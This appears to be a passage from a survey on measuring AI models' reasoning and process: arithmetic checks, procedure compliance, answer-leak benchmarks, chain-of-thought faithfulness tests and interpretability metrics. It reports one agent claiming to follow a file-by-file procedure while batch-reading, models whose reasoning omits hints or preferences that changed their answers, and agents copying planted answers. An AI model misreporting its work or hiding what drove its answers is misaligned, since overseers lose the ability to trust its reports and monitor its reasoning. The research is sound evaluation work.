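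*ENGTRACE* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence on current models, because the researchers have since added models from 2026 to their engineering benchmark. The benchmark has 150 templates, each a short program that generates a problem and every intermediate value in a reference solution. Eleven models answered 15 versions of each problem. A program then recalculated every line of arithmetic it could read in their responses.

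Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 98.7% and 98.8% on final answers. But the program flagged at least one calculation in 14.3% of Claude's correct answers and in only 0.6% of DeepSeek's. Claude showed more arithmetic, with 5.3 readable calculations per response against DeepSeek's 3.3, but that difference is far too small to explain the gap. Qwen3-235B had the highest flag rate, at 23.2%.

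The flags are mostly right, since an expert who gave a verdict on 189 of them confirmed 171. Some flagged errors may be trivial, because the program also flags results that are wrong only in the last digit.

In a separate study of 300 responses from five other models, three experts marked every step. The arithmetic program and a language-model judge together found only 36% of the steps that the experts had marked as flawed in responses that reached correct answers.

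Misstated rules were especially hard to detect. The team planted 60 of them in solutions with correct answers. None of the fixed checks flagged any, and four language-model judges recognised at most about a third. Checking the numbers is not enough, because a solution can state the wrong rule and still contain correct arithmetic. The flag rates therefore cannot be used to estimate how often a model's reasoning is flawed, and simply scaling them up would not fix this, because the share of missed errors may differ between models.

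Gull and colleagues also measured how many of the reference solution's intermediate values appeared in each response. For the four models with the lowest scores, even responses with wrong final answers contained 46% to 59% of these values. A grade based only on the final answer would hide this partial success. But a low share doesn't prove the reasoning was bad, because a valid shortcut can skip some of the values.

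All these checks apply to the solution that the model presents. Gull and colleagues did not grade the separate reasoning text that some models produce first. If a solution contains a wrong calculation but ends in the right answer, the error may have been too small to matter, a later error may have cancelled it, or the model may not have used that calculation to get its answer. Grading can therefore establish that a derivation contains a false step, but not that the derivation records how the model computed the answer. Testing whether it does requires changing the input, for example by adding a hint and seeing whether the written reasoning acknowledges it.

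A program can check every step of a formal proof, which avoids the errors of human and model judges. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, asked models to write such proofs in a very simple formal language. They found that models often write an invalid step in a proof and then reject the same step when they see it on its own. Mechanical checking shows whether the written proof is valid, but it only works for tasks that can be expressed in a formal language.

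### Did the agent follow the instructed procedure?

Sometimes the procedure is part of the assignment. An auditor might tell an agent to open every file individually, because a summary of the whole batch could miss an irregularity. *The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) tested whether models follow such instructions. In the main experiment, Shin gave six models 50 files, a tool for reading a single file, and another for processing many at once. Shin then used the log of tool calls to calculate the share of files each model read individually.

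Under the default wording, that share was 0% in all 60 sessions. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to the procedure and then used the batch tool in all ten of its sessions. But Shin gives the default wording as "check these files", which does not ask the agent to read each file individually. If that was the whole instruction, using the batch tool broke no rule, although an agent that had promised to read each file still gave a false account of its work.

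The results under the wording "do NOT batch read" are easier to interpret. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o-mini read every file individually, GPT-4o read none that way, and Llama 3.3 read 10%. Removing the batch tools raised average compliance from 0% to 75%, and a single correction from the user produced compliance in all 30 sessions in which Shin tried it.

Compliance also depended on the procedure. When the task required a reason for each decision, models recorded one in 97% of cases. But they found and masked personal data before starting an analysis in only 4% of cases, even though that task offered no batch tool as a shortcut. Shin attributes this to training that rewards good text and ignores the steps behind it. The comparisons did not vary the training reward, so they do not directly test this explanation. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

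Shin also argues that nobody can reliably tell from text alone whether an agent followed a procedure. Let Y be the agent's text and B its behaviour, and define the residual

D = B − E[B | Y],

which is the part of the behaviour that the text does not predict. Shin's theorem states that I(D; f(Y)) = 0 for any judgement f(Y) based on the text. In other words, the judgement carries no information about the residual. The argument uses the data processing inequality, a standard result that processing a signal cannot add information about its source.

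The theorem assumes that the same text can accompany different behaviour and that the residual is statistically independent of the text. The first assumption is realistic, since an agent can write "I read each file" whether or not it did. The result depends almost entirely on the second assumption.

Let B be 1 if the agent followed the procedure and 0 if not, and let p(y) be the probability that it did, given the text y. The residual, B − p(y), is then 1 − p(y) or −p(y), so its possible values depend on p(y). If every text leaves some doubt, the residual can be independent of the text only if p(y) is the same for every text. For a yes-or-no question, the theorem therefore assumes that the text is uninformative about the answer.

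If the same words can accompany either behaviour, a reader cannot be certain which one occurred, but may still guess better than chance. Suppose half of all runs follow the procedure, and the final report makes a specific remark about every file in 90% of those runs and in 30% of the others. A reader who trusts only reports with such remarks will be right 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 80% of the time. That advantage would disappear if agents learned to write the remarks whether or not they had read the files individually.

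Shin's experiment with human readers does not show how informative real texts are. Nine people read the text from 29 items and labelled each as genuine, partial or false compliance. By majority vote, they recognised none of the 15 compliant sessions. Random guessing would have recognised about five, so the readers seem to have been too suspicious. Six language models averaged between 40% and 53% correct on the same items. Shin compares this with the 33% expected from random guessing, but labelling every session compliant would have scored 52%.

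If a tool log is complete, counting the calls in it shows whether the agent opened each file individually, because fifty separate calls to the reading tool leave a different record from one batch call. The harness writes the log, so the record does not depend on what the model claims. The log does not show whether the agent used what it read, since the agent could open all 50 files one at a time and base its whole report on the first three.

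## Changing the input to find what a success depended on

An experimenter can test whether an agent used a file it opened by changing the file's contents, keeping everything else the same, and seeing whether the answer changes. Luo and Peng do this in AcquaBench, which tests whether an agent succeeded with the information the benchmark meant to provide or with an answer it came across during the test. They call this success provenance.

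### Three versions of each question

AcquaBench takes its questions from HotpotQA, where each answer requires combining facts from several Wikipedia passages. The agent searches a small collection of passages and gives a short answer. Luo and Peng ran each question under three conditions:

- CLEAN: the agent can search only the passages that the benchmark provides.
- GOLD: one passage also contains a planted sentence that states the correct answer.
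- SHAM: the same passage contains the same planted sentence, but with a wrong answer in it.

Each wrong answer came from another question and matched the correct one in type (a number, a name or other text) and approximate length. The question, the model, the search method and the scoring stayed the same.

One question asks who wrote the screenplay for Alain Resnais's second film. Under CLEAN, the model Llama-3.1-8B incorrectly named Resnais and two other people. Under GOLD, it found the planted sentence and correctly answered "Alain Robbe-Grillet". Under SHAM, the planted sentence credited the screenplay to Oldham County, and the model answered "Oldham County".

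Let Y_C, Y_G and Y_S be 1 if the agent answers correctly under CLEAN, GOLD and SHAM, and 0 if it doesn't. Luo and Peng calculate two average differences:

Δ_GC = E[Y_G − Y_C]

Δ_GS = E[Y_G − Y_S]

The first measures how much the score rises when the correct answer is available. The second measures how much the score depends on the planted answer being correct. The following invented results show why an experimenter needs both. Four refund agents each handle the same 100 tickets, with and without a leftover file of expected amounts:

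| Invented agent | Correct, no file (CLEAN) | Correct, right amounts in file (GOLD) | Correct, wrong amounts in file (SHAM) | GOLD − CLEAN | GOLD − SHAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the file | 70 | 70 | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| Checks its work more carefully after finding any file | 70 | 80 | 80 | +10 | 0 |
| Often copies the amount | 70 | 90 | 40 | +20 | +50 |
| Often copies the amount, but the extra text distracts it | 70 | 70 | 30 | 0 | +40 |

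With GOLD − CLEAN alone, the careful agent looks like a copier, and the distracted copier looks like an agent that ignores the file. GOLD − SHAM separates agents that copy from agents that don't, but it doesn't show how much the leak raised the score. For the distracted copier, the leak didn't raise the score at all.

### What AcquaBench found

Of 150 sampled questions, 135 were suitable for the main test. The agent attempted each question through four interfaces, which presented the passages as search results, tool records, memory entries or reports from another agent. That makes 540 runs per model in each condition. All four interfaces used the same search engine and passages, so Luo and Peng did not treat them as separate experiments. They calculated their 95% intervals by resampling whole questions.

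| Model | CLEAN | GOLD | SHAM | GOLD − CLEAN, points | GOLD − SHAM, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.0% | 70.9% | 45.0% | 18.0 (12.4 to 24.1) | 25.9 (19.6 to 32.4) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 67.0% | 83.9% | 60.0% | 16.9 (11.9 to 22.4) | 23.9 (18.0 to 30.2) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 72.0% | 83.3% | 64.3% | 11.3 (6.7 to 16.5) | 19.1 (13.5 to 24.8) |

For all three models, success depended partly on whether the planted answer was correct. The models still answered 45% to 64% of the questions correctly under SHAM, so they did not simply copy whatever they found. When Luo and Peng removed obvious signs of planting, such as a fixed title and unusually short documents, Llama still scored 63.0% under GOLD and 38.5% under SHAM, so the effect did not come from those signs.

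The suitable questions had shorter answers than the rejected ones, averaging about 2.5 words compared with 8.2. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may treat a stray sentence differently. Because Luo and Peng planted the answers themselves, the results do not show how often agents find leaked answers in ordinary benchmarks.

The leak also affected a comparison between models. Under CLEAN, the larger Qwen model led the smaller one by 5.0 points (0.2 to 10.2). Under GOLD, it trailed by 0.6 points (5.2 behind to 4.1 ahead), which doesn't show that the smaller model is better. Even the evidence that the gap shrank is thin, since the interval for the change runs from 0.2 to 10.9 points. The measured gap shrank partly because the smaller model had more room to gain. It failed 178 runs under CLEAN, while the larger model failed 151.

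### Help, harm and single runs

The gap between GOLD and SHAM combines any help from the right answer with any harm from the wrong one. Comparing each with CLEAN does not fully separate them, because a planted sentence may have an effect of its own, whatever answer it contains. Suppose the sentence itself changes the score by s points, a right answer adds h, and a wrong answer takes away w. For Llama, the results give

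s + h = 18.0

s − w = −8.0

These are two equations with three unknowns. If s is 0, the right answer helped by 18 points and the wrong one hurt by 8. If the sentence distracts the model and by itself lowers the score by 5 points, the right answer helped by 23 and the wrong one hurt by 3. In both cases h + w is 26, which matches the measured gap apart from rounding. A fourth condition, with the same sentence but no answer in it, could estimate s, but AcquaBench does not have one.

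The averages don't show what caused any particular success either. Luo and Peng flag a GOLD run if it succeeded, the matching CLEAN run failed, and the agent saw the planted sentence before it answered. They flag 68 of the 450 successful GOLD runs by Qwen2.5-32B. In most of the other 382, the model had also succeeded under CLEAN, so it may have copied the answer or worked it out again. The cause is uncertain even in a flagged run, because the planted sentence can change what the agent searches for next and lead it to the answer by another route. Luo and Peng use the flagged runs as case studies and base their conclusions on the averages.

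### An answer split across two passages

Another test split the evidence for each answer across passages. One planted sentence might say that a film is dedicated to "Key-fbbab9ed", and another that this key denotes Sam Phillips. SHAM linked the key to someone else. On 36 questions, GOLD beat SHAM by 11.8 points for Llama (interval 2.8 to 21.5) and by 14.6 for Qwen2.5-32B (interval 5.6 to 25.0). For Qwen, GOLD beat CLEAN by only 4.2 points, with an interval that includes zero, so comparing GOLD only with CLEAN would have missed the dependence.

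Luo and Peng also tried to detect copying from traces alone, by looking for a single passage that shares many words with both the question and the agent's answer. When one sentence revealed the answer, their detector separated flagged runs from genuine CLEAN successes very well, with an AUROC of 0.929 for Llama and 0.968 for Qwen2.5-32B. When the answer was split in two, the AUROC fell to 0.376 and 0.142, worse than guessing. The matched experiment could still find the dependence, but it requires control over what the agent reads, so it can't be used on traces already collected.

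An experimenter can also change more than intended. In a third test, the planted sentences gave shortened answers, such as "Peachtree St." for "Peachtree Street", but the scoring program compared each answer with the full form. Qwen2.5-32B scored 10.5 points lower under GOLD than under CLEAN. The leak may have harmed the model, or the program may only have marked some copied answers wrong. The design can't distinguish the two.

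### Does the written reasoning mention the hint?

Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. A cue test checks whether a known influence on the answer appears in this text. The experimenter adds a hint to a question, finds the cases where the hint changed the answer, and looks for any mention of the hint in the reasoning.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues gave two models multiple-choice questions with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Young reports these figures in *Lie to Me* (2026), a follow-up that tested 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download.

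Young asked each model 498 questions without a hint and then again with a hint pointing to a wrong option. A hint counted as influential if the model changed its answer to that option. The acknowledgement rate is

(influenced runs whose reasoning acknowledges the hint) / (all influenced runs).

Written hints changed the answer in 10,276 runs. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as judge, found an acknowledgement in 69.7% of them, with rates for individual models from 39.7% to 89.9%. Young also classified the same runs with a second method, which searched for keywords and sent unclear cases to a panel of three other models:

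| Source of the hinted answer | Acknowledged, according to Claude | Acknowledged, according to keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader's expected answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The measured rate for the professor hint depends heavily on what counts as acknowledging it. The keyword search accepts any reasoning that mentions the professor's view, while Claude had to decide whether the reasoning relied on it. With Claude as judge, DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, far above the earlier 39%. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed since the earlier measurement, and that the judge accepted a wider range of acknowledgements. The difference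 between the two figures therefore does not show that the model became more likely to acknowledge hints.

The label "influenced" can also be wrong. Adding any sentence to a question may change a model's answer, and a changed answer will sometimes match the hint by luck. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) therefore defines the effect of a hint towards answer X as

P(answer = X | hint) − P(answer = X | no hint).

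The second term matters because models tend to choose the first options in a list, with or without a hint. Suppose 50 answers change to the hinted option, but 10 of them would have changed after any added sentence. A model that acknowledges the hint in all the other 40 cases, where the hint did cause the change, scores only 80%.

This error can be reduced by sampling the model's answers both with and without the hint, as *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes. *CRoS* (2026) reduces it by using only questions that the model answers correctly without a hint, adding hints towards wrong answers, and avoiding multiple choice, so that a lucky match is less likely.

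### What an omission shows

If a hint changed a model's answer but the reasoning doesn't mention the hint, someone who relied on that reasoning would miss a cause of the answer. People who monitor agents by reading their reasoning could miss causes in the same way. The omission doesn't show that the stated steps played no part, or that the model was trying to hide something.

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) distinguish unfaithful reasoning from incomplete reasoning. A hint might lead a model to look harder for evidence in favour of option B, write that evidence down and choose B because of it. The written evidence would be a real step towards the answer, even though the text omits the hint. To test whether the text mattered, they replaced the reasoning with three dots in cases where three small models had not mentioned the hint. This changed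 more than 20% of the answers in many settings, and 60% in one, so the reasoning had contributed to those answers despite omitting the hint.

A hint could also work by, for instance, causing one badly illogical step or slightly biasing many steps. *Thought Branches* (2025) proposes restarting the model from different points in its reasoning and comparing the final answers to locate where the hint takes effect.

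Zaman and Srivastava also sampled repeatedly and calculated the chance that at least one of k attempts would mention the hint. For one model and the professor hint, this chance approached 90% at k = 16. They take this rise as a sign that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is really incompleteness. But if each attempt independently mentions the hint with probability p, the chance of at least one mention in 16 attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^16, which reaches 90% when p is only about 13%. At that rate, someone who reads a single attempt would still find no mention of the hint about 87% of the time. More attempts made little difference for hints hidden in data tags or in a pattern of black squares.

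Which text the monitor reads also matters. In Young's keyword count, the model GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93% of its reasoning texts and in none of its final answers. Young calls this suppression, but a keyword count can't show whether the model suppressed the hint or left it out because final answers are usually much shorter.

The position of the hint matters as well. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 open-weight models information about a user's preferences, such as political views. The same text appeared either in the user's message or in a tool result. They measured how often an answer followed the preference and how often the reasoning stated the decision to follow it. Multiplying the first rate by one minus the second gives the share of all answers that follow the preference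 silently:

silent following = P(follows) × (1 − P(states the decision | follows)).

When an answer followed the preference, every model stated the decision less often if the information had come from a tool. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. A monitor tested only on hints in user messages could therefore do much worse on an agent that gets most of its information from tools.

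Some of these answers may have agreed with the user's preference by chance. To reduce this problem, Gema and colleagues kept only cases in which the model had taken no firm position without the preference information. But each preference had two possible sides, so a model that took sides without regard to the user would still agree about half the time. Between 43% and 58% of the answers agreed, depending on the condition. These percentages therefore don't show how many answers the information changed, and some of the explanations that don't mention the preference may be accurate.

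### Applying a learned law to a new task

Researchers can also test process by changing the task. A model that has learned a general law should be able to apply it to related problems, while a model that relies on shortcuts suited to the original task may fail on them.

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to planetary motion. Kepler used geometric patterns in planets' orbits to predict where the planets would be. Newton's laws explained those patterns and also let people calculate other things, such as how strongly the sun pulls on a planet. Vafa and colleagues trained a neural network on 10 million sequences of positions from simulated solar systems. It predicted the next positions in new systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 is a perfect fit). This measurement is enough for someone who only wants to know where the planets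 will be in similar systems.

To test whether the network had learned Newton's law, they trained it a little further to predict forces. According to the law, the force between two bodies is

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. The network received the true force at 1% of the points on the orbits in our own solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. In a larger experiment, the researchers searched for the formula that best described its predictions of the force's strength. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which does not even include distance.

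Vafa and colleagues ran a control to check whether the task was possible. They gave a simple prediction method the same force data along with the true masses, positions and velocities. The formula search then recovered Newton's law in all five samples, so neither the search nor a lack of force data explains the network's failure.

But the control had an advantage because it received the masses directly. The path of a light planet around a heavy sun barely depends on the planet's mass, so the network could hardly work out that mass from the orbit. This probably doesn't explain the whole failure, because two other tests also went badly. In the test on our solar system, the researchers scaled the forces on each orbit so that the masses no longer mattered, and the predictions were still poor. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and its force predictions did not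 follow Newton's law either.

Results for the board game Othello were more mixed. Networks trained on lists of moves almost always predicted a legal next move. To test whether the networks used the board, Vafa and colleagues briefly retrained them on new labels assigned to boards. Different sequences of moves can lead to the same board, and a network that used the board should give those sequences the same label. It should also usually give different labels to sequences that lead to different boards. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) scored 0.70 on the first test and 0.62 on the second. An identical network with no training on Othello scored 0.71 and 0.84.

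The trained network was especially likely to confuse different boards that allowed the same legal moves. Vafa and colleagues conclude that it may track only as much of the board as it needs to choose a legal move. But it had learned something useful about the board in training. It correctly identified which player had more pieces 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the untrained transformer.

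Failure on a new task can have other causes too. The extra training may not draw on structure the network already contains, and the test covers only the law the researcher chose to look for. In a small experiment, the researchers gave three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) 450 positions of a planet and the force values for 10 of them, without saying that the values were forces. Most of the models' predictions for the remaining points were poor. All three could presumably have stated Newton's law if asked, so the experiment tested whether they would apply it without being told it was relevant.

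## Scores used to show that a behaviour has been explained

Researchers who explain a model's behaviour by its internal workings usually report a score for the explanation. This score is also an outcome measurement, but of the explanation rather than the model. A good score supports the explanation only to the extent that a wrong or empty explanation would have scored worse.

### Scores for a circuit

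Suppose a researcher claims that a circuit of 20 parts in the refund agent's model compares the purchase date with the deadline. To score the circuit, she disables the rest of the network, for example by fixing every other part at its average activity. Let F be the average amount by which the model's raw score for "approve" exceeds its raw score for "refuse" on a set of valid requests. F(M) is the value for the full model, F(C) the value for the circuit alone, and F(∅) the value with the circuit disabled as well. A common formula for circuit faithfulness is

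faithfulness = (F(C) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅)).

If F(M) is 4.0, F(C) is 3.6 and F(∅) is 0, the circuit is 90% faithful. This percentage estimates how much of the average behaviour on these prompts the circuit reproduces when the rest of the network is disabled in this way.

Another circuit may reproduce the same share of the model's behaviour, as in one small XOR network that had 85 working circuits. The average can also hide errors. If the full model prefers "approve" by 4 on every request, and the circuit prefers it by 7 on half of them and by 1 on the other half, the circuit's average is also 4 and it scores as 100% faithful.

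A faithful circuit may also leave out a backup. Completeness tests for this by removing the same parts, K, from both the circuit and the full model:

incompleteness(K) = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|.

A circuit is complete if this difference is small for every choice of K. Suppose two parts of the model can each compare the dates, but the circuit contains only one of them. Removing that part might cut the circuit's preference to 0 and leave the full model's at 3.5, because the other part can still compare the dates. A circuit of 20 parts has more than a million subsets, so researchers usually test only a sample and may miss a subset for which the difference is large.

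Completeness measures how closely the circuit matches the full model as parts are removed from both. Even a perfect score would not show what the parts compute. For example, if late requests in the test set usually contain an apology, a circuit that detects apologies could score as well as one that compares dates.

### Scores for a sparse autoencoder

Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things. One proposed reason is that a model represents more features than it has neurons, by giving each feature its own direction in the space of activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that tries to recover these features. It turns an activation x into a long list of numbers z₁, …, z_m, most of them zero, and then rebuilds x as

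x̂ = z₁d₁ + … + z_m d_m + b,

where d_j is the direction of feature j and b is a constant. In the standard version, training minimises the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + … + |z_m|).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises the SAE for using many features at once. Researchers often convert the error into explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for a copy no better than the average activation:

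explained variance = 1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − E[x]‖².

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a set of tests for SAEs, also measure how well the model predicts the next word when it has to use the rebuilt activations. With H for its prediction error, the score is

loss recovered = (H with x̂ − H with zeros) / (H with x − H with zeros).

These scores estimate how well an SAE's reconstruction preserves the activations, or their value for predicting the next word. They don't show that the SAE's features are the ones the model uses. An SAE that was just a stored table of activations could in theory score perfectly because, as Karvonen and colleagues point out, an SAE with unlimited features could reconstruct everything perfectly with one feature active at a time.

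*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested four types of SAE on artificial activations made from 3,200 known features, about 20 of them active at a time. Each SAE had the correct number of features and used the correct number at once. When some features were much more common than others, all four types explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, mainly the most common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%, so explained variance could not distinguish the better SAE from the others.

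A large part of the variance may be easy to explain. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) separates the total variance of GPT-2's activations from the part it counts as content. A standard sparse autoencoder (SAE) left 0.7% of the total variance unexplained, but 14.9% of the content variance. SAEs trained under one setting had almost no active features and explained none of the content variance, yet left only 4.6% of the total unexplained.

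### Scores for a description

An SAE can have tens of thousands of features, so researchers often use language models to describe them. Korznikov and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini up to 15 passages that strongly activated a feature and asked for a short description. A second copy of the model then read 100 passages, half of which activated the feature, and used the description to predict which ones did. The score is the share of correct predictions:

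score = ½ P(predicts active | active) + ½ P(predicts inactive | inactive).

The score estimates how well the description separates passages that activate the feature from randomly chosen passages that don't. The two kinds are equally common, so guessing scores 50%.

A description can score well and still be too broad. Suppose a feature responds only to the word "plaintiff", and the description is "legal language". Few randomly chosen passages are about law, so few will expose the error. Testing on equal numbers of passages that do and don't activate the feature also inflates scores for rare features. If a feature is active in one passage in 1,000, a description that is right 90% of the time on both kinds of passage scores 90%. But in ordinary text, fewer than 1% of the passages that fit the description will activate the feature.

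The test passages also have to be new. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) explains that a description can fit the text it came from partly by luck, and its score then falls towards chance on other text. In that work, scores fell more on new text for ordinary models than for models with mostly zero weights.

Description scores can detect real differences between networks. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), neurons scored 0.866 in a network designed to have few of them active at once, compared with 0.605 in an ordinary network that predicted text equally well. The sparse network's neurons are therefore easier to describe. The score does not show whether the network uses them as the descriptions suggest, because it depends only on when a neuron is active and not on what its activity causes.

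### The same tests on random networks

If a score measures what a network has learned, it should be lower for a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the activations of five versions of each model:

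- The ordinary trained model.
- A model with all its weights replaced by random numbers. Each set of weights kept its original mean and variance.
- The same, except that the model kept its trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each word or word fragment.
- The model as it was before any training.
- A control, in which the trained model received fresh random numbers for every word, so that the same word never looked the same twice.

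A language model described 100 features from each SAE and was then scored on how well it could pick out passages where the words that activated the feature were correctly marked. For the largest Pythia model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. Explained variance was also broadly similar for the trained and random versions. The random versions of the smallest models had relatively low description scores, and earlier work on one-layer networks had also found a clear difference between trained and random networks. Loss recovered does not help in this comparison, because a random network predicts text badly whether or not its activations are rebuilt.

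The descriptions of the random networks' features may well have been accurate. A random network still treats each word consistently, so one of its features can respond to a single word, and a description that names the word will predict the feature well. Heap and colleagues therefore measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different words:

entropy = −Σ p_w log p_w,

where p_w is the share of the feature's activity that falls on word w. A feature that responds to one word has an entropy of 0. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as it would if those layers contained more abstract features. In the random networks it tended to be lower and did not rise in this way. High entropy is not proof of abstraction, though, because the control also had high entropy and its inputs were noise.

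Heap and colleagues' result shows that a high average description score is weak evidence of learned computation unless a random network scores clearly lower on the same test. They do not claim that SAEs find nothing of value in trained models.

Later work suggests that some other scores do better, but not all. Karvonen and colleagues compared trained and random versions of the billion-parameter Pythia model. The description scores differed only slightly, but two other tests clearly separated the versions. One checks whether a single feature can identify a concept such as sentiment, and the other checks whether removing a few features stops a classifier from relying on a misleading cue. However, the random version scored higher on a test of whether different concepts use different features.

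*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) reports a similar check on image models. Scores for how well features matched concepts labelled by people fell sharply for an untrained SAE and for random activations. Another score, CKNNA, was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones.

### Random parts in the autoencoder

Korznikov and colleagues left the language model unchanged and made parts of the SAE random. In one version, the feature directions d_j stayed at their random starting values throughout training. In another, the part that determines which activations switch each feature on was random. In a third, training could adjust the directions but had to keep them close to their starting values.

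The third version came close to an ordinary SAE on every test. It explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for the ordinary SAE, and its descriptions scored 0.88, compared with 0.90. It did as well or better on a test of causal editing, which changes a few features to, for example, make the model place Paris in Japan without changing its answer about which language Parisians speak.

But this version was far from random. "Close" meant a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with the starting direction, so up to 36% of a direction's squared length could be new. The part that selects features was also free to learn. When the directions were completely fixed, explained variance fell to 58% and the editing score fell from 0.72–0.74 to 0.57–0.62, so those two tests do respond to learning.

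The test of whether a single feature identifies a concept was less sensitive. In one comparison, an SAE with fixed random directions scored 0.70, the same as the ordinary SAE. Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance. They recommend that developers of new SAEs report these partly random versions as a baseline.

A failure to beat a baseline is informative only if the test could have detected a real effect. Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, compared language models' activations with recordings of people's brains. In 196 of 414 comparisons, the models' features predicted the recordings better than a simple baseline. None of these 196 results held up under stricter controls, such as random features or the model's own features shifted in time. To check that part of the method could succeed, Jia compared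 brain recordings with one another. One dataset passed all nine of these checks and another passed none, so the language models' failure on the second dataset is less informative.

### Three criteria, three winners

The word "faithful" has several definitions, and they can disagree even when every measurement is exact. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, study explanations that say which parts of an input mattered. They compare three criteria, where s is the model's score for its answer:

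- Infidelity: an explanation gives each part of the input an importance value, and the criterion measures how far these values are from the true effects. If the experimenter removes one part at a time, it is the average of (importance − drop in s)². Lower is better.
- Sufficiency: s(full input) − s(only the parts the explanation selects). Lower is better, because the selected parts should be enough to support the answer.
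- Comprehensiveness: s(full input) − s(input without the selected parts). Higher is better, because the answer should depend on those parts.

In their worked example, the input has four parts, called A to D here, and s is 20 when all four are present. Removing A lowers s by 12, removing B by 3, C by 2 and D by 1. Three explanations give the parts different importance values, and each selects the two parts it ranks highest:

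| Importance of A, B, C, D | Selected parts | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | A and B | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | B and C | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | C and D | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each explanation does best on one criterion. The first gives the exact effect of removing each part alone, but keeping only A and B produces a score of just 1. Removing C and D together also leaves a score of 1, so the third explanation does best on comprehensiveness. Because the parts work in combination, the effect of removing several of them is not the sum of their separate effects.

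A circuit can be scored by running it alone, which resembles the sufficiency test, or by disabling it in the full model, which resembles the comprehensiveness test. A circuit can do well on the first and badly on the second if another part of the network can produce the same behaviour when the circuit is disabled.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the right criterion depends on what the explanation claims and what people will use it for. In the United States, a lender that refuses credit has to state its principal reasons. The researchers imagine an applicant whose short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 to the model's risk score, but only when both are present. Late payments add 3, and recent credit applications add 2.5.

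A method that divides joint effects equally assigns 2 to each of the first two factors, so a notice with room for two reasons would name the late payments and the recent applications instead. But correcting either of the first two factors would lower the risk score by 4, more than correcting either the late payments or the recent applications. The notice therefore divides responsibility defensibly but gives the applicant poor advice. Measuring the model better would not settle whether dividing responsibility or advising the applicant matters more.

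### Do researchers state their assumptions?

A score can support a causal explanation if certain assumptions hold, such as that the circuit has no backup. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, examined whether papers state these assumptions. One person coded ten papers, chosen deliberately from four areas of research, using their abstracts and passages found by searching the main text. Two people then independently coded 30 papers:

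| Question | Result for the ten papers | Agreement on the 30 papers | Cohen's κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the abstract make a causal claim and say what justifies it? | 8 imply a causal claim; 2 state one without justifying it | 80% | 0.56 |
| Does the paper state the assumptions the claim needs? | 6 partly; 4 not at all | 57% | 0.26 |
| Does it test whether they could be false? | 3 partly; 7 not at all | 77% | 0.52 |
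| Does it treat a good score as causal support without stating the assumptions separately? | 5 yes; 3 partly; 2 no | 77% | 0.43 |

Cohen's κ corrects for agreement by chance. It is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

On the second question, the coders agreed 57% of the time, which is not much better than the roughly 42% expected if they had chosen labels at random in the same proportions.

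Between 19 and 26 of the 30 papers treated a good score as support for a causal claim, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the coders' disagreements. Lin and Liu say their most robust finding is that none of the papers had a section devoted to its assumptions. This result was almost guaranteed, because the coders saw only each paper's title, abstract, research area, venue and year, and an abstract cannot contain such a section or show what the body of the paper assumes.

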